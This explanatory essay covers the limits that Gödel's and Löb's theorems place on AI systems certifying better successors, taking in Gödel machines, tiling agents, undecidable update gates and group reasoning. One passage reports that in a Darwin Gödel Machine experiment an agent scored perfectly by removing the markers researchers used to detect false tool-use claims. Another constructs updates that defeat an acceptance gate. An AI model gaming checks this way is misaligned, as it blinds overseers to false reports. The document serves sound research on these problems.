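In 1950, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing an adult mind directly. Hall recounts Turing's estimate that sixty people, each producing a thousand digits of program a day, might write an adult mind in fifty years. Turing expected the teacher of the child program to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

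For decades this did not work. Hall says that Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the open-ended learning that researchers wanted, but stopped making progress after a promising start. He also points out that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. A designer needs some ability and knowledge, but the lack of a complete theory of the chimpanzee mind doesn't explain why chimpanzees can't do it, since people don't have a complete theory of the human mind either.

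Engineers now make the most capable AI systems by a method much like the one Turing described. They write the code for a neural network and a training procedure, but not the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. To train a language model, the procedure starts with random weights, has the network predict the next word in a piece of text, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats the prediction and adjustment an enormous number of times. Further training may reward the model for completing tasks or reaching answers that a computer can check. The engineers have to understand this procedure, which combines search, computing time and data, but they don't have to understand the network it produces.

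AI developers still don't fully understand the networks they build. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, shifted its focus from trying to explain the models fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, so it does have a partial understanding.

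The models have done mathematics that people had not managed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

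The proof is the kind of test Mahoney had in mind, since it was extremely hard to find but a machine can check it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So for at least part of the work, the model was better than an expert at finding a proof.

This is superiority in performance, not in formal strength. People wrote Lean's rules and axioms, and a program that checked every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though it would have taken impractically long. PA plus Con(PA) is the opposite case, a system formally stronger than its designer but with no particular skill at finding proofs. Claude's achievement is much closer to what Good meant by intelligence, though his ultraintelligent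 machine would have to surpass people in every intellectual activity, not just mathematics.

Good's prediction also depends on whether machines can design machines. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It is evidence that an AI system can do a substantial part of designing its successors. It doesn't measure intelligence, since a system could lead much of the research without being better at it than the people it works with.

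## Proving that a more capable successor can be trusted

Gödel's theorems constrain a designer who wants proof that a successor is safe or better before switching it on. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Utility is a score that the designers define, such as the total reward the machine will collect over the rest of its life.

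### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, the utility function, and whatever the designers assume about the environment, including probabilities. The search works as follows:

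1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It builds a proof line by line. Its instructions only let it add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observation of the machine's own state, so it cannot insert an invalid step.
3. It checks whether the last line is a theorem of one particular form: running the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
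4. If so, and if the stated time has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace even the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search for something better, so it switches only when it has proved that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent. But consistency is not enough, because a consistent machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being sound, which the machine cannot prove.

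Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. If a change doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or not making it. Schmidhuber also imagines an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. A machine with a long set-up phase could quickly prove that it should skip the rest of the set-up and start pressing.

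Other rewrites have no proof. Schmidhuber writes that even with unlimited computing power, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". A real machine would also miss any improvement whose proof is too long for it to find. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since people often adopt improvements based on experience.

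### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine faces a special difficulty when the new version will also make decisions by finding proofs. Schmidhuber points out that the machine must show the first rewrite to be useful given all the later rewrites it leads to. The old version therefore has to reason about decisions that the new version will base on proofs nobody has found yet. The obvious way to do this is to argue that whatever the new version proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way:

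> Let T be a formal system that contains elementary arithmetic, and let P be a statement in its language. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it already proves P. The second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T), so T can prove Con(T) only if it also proves 0 = 1.

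The general theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and let T* be T with the extra axiom not-P. T* proves that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true, contradicting not-P. T* also proves that if T does not prove P, then adding not-P to T causes no contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding not-P to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

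### The Löbian obstacle

Consider a designer that reasons in T and takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T, but thinks much faster. The successor will consider actions that never occurred to the designer. The designer might try to justify building it like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
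2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, the successor will take only safe actions.

The designer can read the successor's code to verify that it acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. The designer must also prove that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. But if the designer also reasons in T, Löb's theorem implies that it can prove this for a given action only if T already proves that action safe. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The designer would have to examine every action in advance, which would leave little point in building a faster successor.

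The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of its designer. A successor with more axioms is no easier to approve, because the designer would have to prove in T that everything T proves is true, and that whatever the extra axioms add is true as well.

The forum comment *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* distinguishes the Löbian obstacle from the Gödel machine's other limitation, that some good rewrites have no proof. A designer could probably do without a few odd designs that are safe but not provably safe. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because it blocks the most natural argument for trusting a whole class of successors, including copies of a designer that works well.

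### From a mailing list to tiling agents

Yudkowsky raised the problem on the SL4 mailing list in October 2004. In a post on 21 October, he defended the claim that a Gödel machine can switch to a new proof-verifier only if it proves that every statement the new verifier accepts is true. Wei Dai, another list member, thought this requirement was too strong. The purpose of a new verifier is speed, so the machine needs to prove only that the old and new verifiers accept the same statements. This can be much easier because it doesn't require proving that either verifier is right.

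Yudkowsky replied that a faster verifier is not necessarily an improvement, even if it agrees with the slower one. If a machine's program keeps pressing a button that shocks the machine, doubling the program's speed would double the number of shocks. The machine can count a speed-up as progress only if it assumes that its activity is worthwhile, and Löb's theorem makes that assumption hard to justify when the activity is proving theorems.

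Yudkowsky suggested judging the two parts of the machine by different standards. A new verifier would have to accept only what the old one would have accepted. Any other rewrite would have to raise expected utility on the assumption that the verifier is correct. Some code, such as the connection between the two parts, could then never change, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying. Yudkowsky had not worked out the mathematics and warned that the idea might contain a catastrophic flaw. Wei Dai replied, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted the next day, that carefully chosen initial axioms would achieve the same result without any change to Schmidhuber's design.

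Others on the list questioned the demand for proof. Michael Roy Ames observed that people accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on, whereas a Gödel machine needs complete proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that such a machine would miss improvements that can't be proved from its axioms. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 22 October, Goertzel suggested that a system that tolerated contradictions could escape this limitation, but with "significant and obvious risks".

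Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff later formalised the problem by studying "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft of their paper in 2013. The most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into the Löbian obstacle. The paper gave technical ways around it but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

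### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way to prove that a successor can be trusted is to give it weaker axioms than the designer's. In the sequence of systems that starts with Peano arithmetic (PA) and adds one consistency statement at a time, S₂ proves that S₁ is consistent. S₂ can therefore also prove that whenever S₁ proves that a particular program never does a particular thing, the claim is true. If the claim were false, a finite run of the program would show it, so S₁ would also prove the claim's negation and be inconsistent. Many safety claims can take this form, so a designer that reasons in S₂ can approve a successor that acts on safety proofs in S₁.

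Weaker axioms needn't make the successor less intelligent in Good's sense, since it could still be far better at finding proofs. But the axioms keep getting weaker over the generations, because each successor can approve only a successor with weaker axioms than its own. A designer that starts at stage ω, the first infinite stage, can allow for any finite number of generations, but it has to fix that number when it builds the first successor. Starting at a higher stage doesn't allow an endless line of successors either, because any descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

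Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, looked at smaller changes. They expected an advanced AI to modify itself regularly but leave most of its architecture alone most of the time. Like Gödel machines, their agents approve a modification only after proving that it is safe in a certain sense. Under certain assumptions about the external world, the agents can justify such minor modifications despite the obstacle.

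Another approach gives up certainty, much as Ames had suggested. Löb's theorem concerns what a system proves, so it does not apply to an agent that only assigns a probability of 99% to "if my successor proves P, then P". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this point to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

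Probabilistic agents need a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics, and standard probability theory doesn't provide one. It gives every logical consequence of the axioms a probability of 1, as if the agent had already found all the proofs. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an algorithm that assigns a probability to each mathematical statement and revises it over time. They treat the probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

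An algorithm that meets this requirement and reasons from PA becomes almost certain that PA has no short proof of a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the algorithm assigns on day n to there being no such proof shorter than f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases, even if it could not check all the candidate proofs in time. Its current probabilities also agree with its future ones in roughly this sense: on the assumption that it will later give a statement a high probability, it already gives that statement a high probability. However, its probability for Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

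Logical induction shows that a reasoner can come to trust itself without contradiction. It is much less help to a designer who must decide today whether to switch on a particular successor. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

### Can a program judge every update?

Many developers now use automated systems to propose changes to AI agents and a second program, or gate, to accept or reject each change. The gate may be a set of tests or another AI model. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what such a gate can guarantee. They treat agents as programs and require the gate to be a program that always reaches a decision. In their simplest example, an agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever.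 An update is an improvement if it raises the score.

Ideally, the gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. No gate does this for all possible updates. Take an agent that outputs 0, and propose to replace it with a program Q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace the agent with Q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Q is no better than the old agent if the gate accepts it, and an improvement if the gate rejects it. The same trick produces a blind spot in Charlesworth's COAT theorem. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program can score higher than another.

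Moser and colleagues also consider a gate with an easier task. It reads the code of a program that generates proposed updates and must pick out one improvement if there are any. The generator can defeat this gate in the same way, by proposing a program that does badly if chosen and well if not. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either. If a random gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every update, another program could calculate its exact probability of accepting each one and so decide every case correctly, which no program can do. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the update that defeats it harder to find, but that update still exists.

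According to Moser and colleagues, the theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program. But people may have blind spots too. If the person always reached a decision, and a program could reproduce those decisions, someone could build an update that the person misjudges.

An ideal gate would accept every improvement and reject every bad change. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof, as the Gödel machine does, accepts no bad changes if its proof system is sound. However, it must miss infinitely many improvements. A computer can list all the updates that have such proofs, but no computer can list all the real improvements and nothing else. If the gate missed only finitely many, a computer could add them to the list of provable updates and produce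 that complete list.

In this example, the difficulty comes from the old agent. If the new agent outputs 1, running it proves that it does. Showing that this is an improvement also requires proving that the old agent will never output 1, and sometimes no such proof exists.

The guarantees return if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and runs each candidate for a fixed number of steps. It can then run them all and pick a candidate that scores higher than the old agent within the step limit. The trick with Q no longer works, because Q would have to run the entire search within its own step limit. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them in advance. However, an agent that succeeds only after the step limit counts as a failure.

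### Other undecidability results from 2026

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He argues that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent counts as an AGI in this sense. He assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate their interaction, and that some agents qualify while others don't. He infers that any plan for recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an AI certifying its own generality or that of a modified successor.

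The proof uses Rice's theorem about what programs compute, which covers all programs, including those that may run forever. Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget, and he does not show that the theorem still holds for them, which it often won't. For example, if every agent must answer within a million steps and there are finitely many tasks, a program can check an agent by running it on all of them.

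Even if the theorem is correct, it rules out only a procedure that works for every agent. It doesn't prevent a particular AI from proving that a particular successor meets the definition. An AI that understands its own design well might need only that one proof.

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company GaiaLogic, accept that an AI can't certify its successors and try to use this limit. They model an AI as a sequence of formal systems that all meet the conditions of the first incompleteness theorem, so each has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. When a Gödel machine fails to find a proof, it leaves its code unchanged. The AI in this model instead looks for an intermediate claim on which the failed proof got stuck, then tries out two successors, one with the claim as a new axiom and one with its negation.

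Hegelich and colleagues consider two successors to a system, one that adds a claim and one that adds its negation. They prove that if the old system proves the claim, the successor with the negation is inconsistent; if it disproves the claim, the other successor is inconsistent; and if it can do neither, both are consistent. The old system has no general method for determining which case applies, and by the second theorem it cannot prove that either successor is consistent. They therefore propose exploring several successors at once and dropping any that turn out to contradict themselves.

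This filter isn't enough to ensure safety. In the third case neither successor will contradict itself, but if the claim is about arithmetic, one of them has a false axiom. The AI would need other evidence to choose between them, just as a designer needs a reason to add Con(PA), rather than its negation, to PA.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, prove that an AI system cannot have all of the following properties:

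- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- People trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose the system, A, judges whether programs halt on every input. The proof constructs a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run of A. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always halts. If not, G stops. If so, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different output from P's.

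If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only when P is sure to halt. But A can never answer that G always halts. If it did, someone could give G a record of A doing so, together with G's own code. G would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. A must therefore answer "don't know". People who trust A can work out that G always halts, so they have solved a problem that A cannot.

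The result is correct, but it doesn't show that people reason better than A. They solve the problem by assuming that A is accurate, a premise A may not have. Lucas has the same advantage in his contest with the machine, except that here the rules make the premise explicit. A second AI that trusted A would do just as well as the people, and if A is inaccurate, their proof establishes nothing.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If developers retrain A to handle G, the new system has a similar problem of its own. The result also applies to judging whether a program will ever take any action on a given list of harmful actions, provided A always halts and takes none of them itself.

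There are also versions for less demanding systems, including one for systems that always finish and give roughly correct probabilities instead of certain answers. For each such system, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system gives no answer about it.

Another version concerns whether a program halts within T steps. People who trust A have a short proof that a certain program won't halt in that time, but A must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. In this case A could get the answer by running slightly longer, but it lacks the shortcut available to people who trust it.

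A successor could therefore be accurate, trusted and far better than its designer at almost everything, but there would still be at least one question that the designer could answer and the successor could not.

### Testing instead of proving

Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on learning systems that tested their changes. In his "success-story algorithm", a system modifies itself, periodically checks whether reward has been coming in faster since each modification, and undoes those that have not led to a lasting gain. Schmidhuber considers proof much more powerful than testing in theory, partly because it can predict the results of tests that would take too long to run. But these earlier systems worked in practice, and one learned a complex task solely by modifying itself.

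In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues combined this approach with language models. Their system is a coding agent that can edit its own program, including its tools and the way it organises its work. It cannot change the language model that it runs on. The researchers keep an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeat these steps:

1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
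2. Have it study a record of its failures and modify its own code to do better.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Some of the best agents descended from low-scoring ones, which a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded. A Gödel machine would probably have made none of these changes, because nobody knows how to prove that a better file viewer will help a language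 model fix software.

A test can also reveal errors that a proof may miss, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Engineers could prove that a robot will never hit a wall, but if their axioms include the wrong position for the wall, the robot may still hit it. A trial run would expose the mistake even if no one suspected it.

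However, a test covers only the cases that someone tries. Majumdar stresses that good performance on one mix of tasks doesn't guarantee good performance on another. An agent may also learn to pass the test without doing what its designers want. In one of Zhang's experiments, the goal was to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these claims.

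Updates can pass a test and still make an agent worse, even when there is no attempt to cheat. Moser and colleagues describe an agent that can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes it fast at one more task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

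### Proofs about particular designs

Gödel's theorems limit general guarantees, such as a test that correctly judges every possible update or a proof that everything a successor will ever prove is true, but they do not prevent a designer from proving specific properties of one particular successor, especially if its operation has fixed limits.

The Löbian obstacle weakens when the successor acts only on proofs of limited length. Suppose the successor reasons in PA and acts only on proofs of at most a million symbols. For any statement P, PA proves "if P has a PA proof of at most a million symbols, then P". There are only finitely many strings of that length. If one of them is a proof of P, then PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If none is, PA proves this by a finite check of every string, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

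The same reasoning works for any fixed length, but PA cannot in general prove a single statement that covers all lengths, because Löb's theorem applies again. Checking every string would also take far too long, though faster methods exist for some questions of this kind. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that PA can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols reaches a contradiction, using a proof whose length grows only polynomially with n.

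A designer can also prove limits on what the successor does without reasoning about how it thinks. Suppose the successor can affect the world only by sending commands through a short program that blocks every command not on a fixed list. The designer can prove that no other command will get through, however intelligent the successor is and whatever axioms it uses. The proof depends on the short program and on the hardware working as described. The designer still has to decide which commands are safe, including in combinations that only the successor would think of.

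## Whether a group is subject to the same limit as its members

So far the designer has mostly been a single reasoner, but teams build AI systems, and a colleague can often prove or check something that one person can't. A team might therefore escape a limit that applies to each of its members. Whether it does depends largely on how it turns its members' opinions into its own conclusions.

### Pooling what the members know

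A pooled group acts as one reasoner that holds everything its members know and draws all the conclusions that follow. Suppose Ann accepts only what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves, and Ben reasons in S₁, which is PA plus Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Ben can prove that Ann's system is consistent, and Ann can't. But pooling adds nothing to what Ben can prove, because he already accepts everything Ann does. The pair's system is S₁, and if S₁ is consistent, the pair can't prove Con(S₁) any more than Ben can alone.

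In other cases the pool is stronger than any of its members. Suppose Carol accepts PA and the statement that if PA is consistent, then S₁ is too. She can't prove that S₁ is consistent, because she has no proof that PA is. Ben can't prove it either, by the second incompleteness theorem. Together they can, since Ben knows that PA is consistent, and Carol's statement then implies that S₁ is. Their pooled system is S₂, which is S₁ plus Con(S₁). It proves that both Ben's and Carol's systems are consistent, but if PA is sound, it can't prove its own consistency.

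The same limit applies to any group of finitely many members who each reason in a formal system. A computer can list everything the members can prove from their combined axioms, so the group is itself a formal system. If it is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence. Recruiting someone who accepts Con(S₂) turns the group into S₃, which can't prove Con(S₃). Only an infinite group could avoid this. For example, if a group had a separate member for every true statement of arithmetic, no computer could list its axioms.

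A pooled group is therefore in the same position as a single designer. If the group's reasoning is consistent, the group can't prove the consistency of a successor that contains all of that reasoning, but it can still build one by adding an axiom.

Penrose applied his argument to the whole mathematical community, partly to answer the objection that each mathematician might run on a different program. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that mathematicians settle disputes by giving each other arguments that anyone in the field can follow, so any programs they run must agree about what counts as a proof. If they do run programs, a single formal system covers the whole community, and Penrose thought the community could recognise that system's Gödel sentence as true. The objection to Lucas also applies here, because mathematicians who agree on a proof still need some reason to believe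 that their shared system is consistent. Mathematicians also don't fully agree about what counts as a proof, since constructive mathematicians reject some proofs that most of their colleagues accept.

### Members who vouch for each other

Ben can prove that Ann's system is consistent, but Ann can't do the same for Ben. This is true of any two people who reason in consistent systems with enough arithmetic. Suppose that Dan and Eve could each prove the other's system consistent. Dan could then reason as follows:

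1. If my system contained a contradiction, a finite calculation would reveal it, so Eve's system would prove that mine is inconsistent.
2. Eve's system also proves that mine is consistent, so hers would contain a contradiction too.
3. But I have proved that hers is consistent.
4. Therefore, mine is consistent.

Dan's system would then prove its own consistency, so by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. Similar reasoning rules out a circle in which Dan proves Eve's system consistent, Eve proves a third person's consistent, and the third person proves Dan's consistent. Every finite group of this kind therefore includes at least one person whose system no single member can prove consistent. For Ben and Carol, that person is Ben, although together they can prove his system consistent.

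*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) contains a similar result that doesn't involve formal proofs. It concerns "inference devices", physical systems such as people or computers that can answer questions about the world. It shows that two fully independent devices cannot both infer each other, even in a weak sense of "infer".

To see why, we can ask Dan whether Eve is about to answer yes and, at the same time, ask Eve whether Dan is about to answer no. Dan is right only if their answers match, and Eve is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong, however clever they are.

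The difficulty disappears if Eve can hear Dan's answer before giving hers. She can then always be right, though Dan may still be wrong. Colleagues can therefore check each other's work in turn, as engineers do, without ever completely understanding one another.

### Charlesworth's sets of people

Gödel's theorems apply to the pooled group only if it is consistent. Charlesworth's COAT theorem, which shows that any agent whose answers a program can reproduce has a blind spot, doesn't require consistency. Charlesworth applies it to any finite set of people who settle on a single answer to each question and get no outside help. The group can make mistakes. In one of his examples, a group checks a sum of ten-digit numbers correctly but makes an error with thousand-digit numbers.

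Dividing up the work doesn't exempt the group from the limit, because a single step-by-step program can reproduce the outward behaviour of any number of programs running side by side. The group may also include computers to handle the long and tedious parts, but a program can reproduce what they do too. If no program could reproduce the whole group's answers, the people would have to be the reason.

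Charlesworth concludes that the group could not fully understand an AI system that accurately simulates the group's own cognition, even if the software came from an infallible intelligence. He remarks that it might not be surprising if a group failed to understand an AI superior to itself, but his result concerns an AI that is only the group's equal.

The ban on outside help matters because an outsider who hears the group's answer can work out the truth. If the outsider joins, there is another question that the enlarged group cannot answer correctly. A group made up of everyone alive has no outsiders to consult.

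Even then, the members may know more than the group can officially answer. For example, a committee that has to reply yes or no to the question "Will your official reply be no?" can't reply correctly, even though no member is missing any information. Every member can see that either reply would be wrong, and they can say so to each other.

### Popper's societies of predictors

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a related conclusion about whole societies. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that social scientists can discover laws that determine the course of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict that growth, so nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus,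 who predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

Popper found the premise about knowledge convincing in itself, since nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. He also claimed to have a formal proof, which he published in *The Open Universe* (1982). According to his description, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof shows that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper applied this to societies of interacting predictors too and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

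A prediction can also defeat itself once people hear about it. McDonough points out that capitalists could learn from Marx's books what was likely to cause a revolution, and change their practices to prevent one. The programs that produce blind spots similarly determine what someone will predict and then do the opposite.

If Popper is right, a group that builds an AI scientist can't work out in advance everything the AI will teach it, because the group would then already have the knowledge. This limits the group's foresight but doesn't prevent it from building the AI. The group can also still make useful forecasts. A team that starts a program to factorise a large number may know the program will finish by Friday without knowing what the factors are. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics. A group might similarly predict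 that a successor trained in a particular way will be better than any person at mathematics, but not which theorems it will prove.

*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* gives a related limit on prediction. No computer can be guaranteed to predict every system correctly, however early it starts work. The limit also applies to people "individually or in a group", whatever computers or special devices they use. It holds even if the input already contains the correct prediction. The committee has a similar problem, because its difficulty is in giving a correct reply, and more information wouldn't help.

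Popper also recommended that planners pursue one specific goal at a time and correct any harmful side effects, because they can't know what people will learn later. Developers who test each version of an AI before they build the next follow roughly the same method. The method works only if their mistakes are small enough to correct.

### Groups that contradict themselves

Members who are each consistent may still contradict one another. Suppose Ben accepts PA plus Con(PA), and Frank accepts PA plus the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, both systems are consistent, although Frank's has a false axiom. Their pooled system proves both Con(PA) and its negation, so it proves every statement, and Gödel's theorems don't apply to it.

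Ben and Frank could agree to assert only what both of them can prove. Their group would be consistent but weaker than either of them. If a statement follows from PA with Con(PA), and from PA with the negation of Con(PA), then it follows from PA alone, because one of the two additions must be true. The group's theorems are therefore exactly those of PA, so the group cannot prove that PA is consistent, although Ben can.

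Many groups vote instead. Voting can produce a contradiction even when no voter holds contradictory opinions. Suppose that three engineers have to judge a new AI system, and all agree that it is safe if and only if both its software and its hardware are safe:

| | Is the software safe? | Is the hardware safe? | Is the system safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
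| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that a similar problem can affect any procedure that accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal weight and decides every question by the same rule. When questions are connected like the engineers', such a procedure will sometimes produce a contradiction or leave a question unsettled.

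Groups can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. The engineers could vote only on the software and the hardware and deduce the rest, but they would then approve a system that most of them consider unsafe. They could also vote only on the system as a whole and reject it without agreeing on a reason. Whether a group is consistent therefore depends on its rules as well as its members.

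Gödel's theorems don't apply to an inconsistent group, but its consistency proofs are then worthless, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. In practice, a company with contradictory policies doesn't use them to conclude that 0 = 1.

*Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) tries to apply Gödel's theorems to such reasoners. It defines "stable consistency", which is meant to reflect how people are actually consistent, and extends both theorems to formal systems that satisfy a stronger version of it. Stable consistency alone could hardly be enough for the theorems to apply, since a self-correcting program can end up with consistent and complete opinions, some of them false.

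### Humanity's Gödel sentence

Groups also change over time. A company hires people, buys faster computers and learns from experiments, so a formal system that describes its reasoning today may not describe it tomorrow. Much of a group's new information comes from outside the group, so its growth doesn't obviously follow any finite rule, unlike that of Lucas's machines, which keep adding Gödel sentences.

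The limit applies again if a program can simulate the group and everything that will ever affect it. Suppose humanity becomes consistent, its mathematicians write every statement they establish on a public list, and a program simulates the whole process, including all future generations and their experiments. A computer could generate the list by running the program, so the list and its logical consequences would form a formal system. Humanity would then have a Gödel sentence, G, that is true exactly when it never appears on the list.

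People could recognise that G is true as long as nobody ever added it to the list. They know that the Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true. If they always listed what they recognised, they could never recognise G, because listing it would make it false. But suppose they discovered the program, worked out G from it and decided not to write it down. If nobody ever did, G would be true and everyone could see why, so the list would leave out something that humanity understands.

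This reply is a good reason not to equate what a group understands with what it officially asserts. But it assumes that no later generation will write G on the list. People could adopt a rule against doing so, but they couldn't be sure their descendants would keep it. They would also have to discover the program within the simulated history. If someone outside the simulation told them about it, their history would no longer match the program, and G would no longer be their Gödel sentence.

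Replacing "on the list" with "known" creates a further difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a formal version of the Knower Paradox, which starts from PA and the principle that whatever I know is true. Gödel's method produces a sentence that is true exactly when I don't know it. If I knew the sentence, it would be true, so I wouldn't know it. Therefore I don't know it, so it is true. But I have just proved the sentence from premises that I seem to know, so I seem to know it after all.

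The same argument works with "humanity" in place of "I". So considering what humanity knows, rather than what it lists, doesn't remove the limit, at least if "know" has a precise meaning and all the properties people usually expect of knowledge.

Whatever the right answer is, G would matter little in practice. Writing it out would require describing a program that simulates everyone who will ever live, and nobody has suggested why engineers would need to settle whether G is true before building an AI.

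### What groups can build

A group can often do things that its members can't do alone. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* is a preliminary survey of the evidence by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey describes experiments from 1924 to 2015, and groups did better than individuals in most of them.

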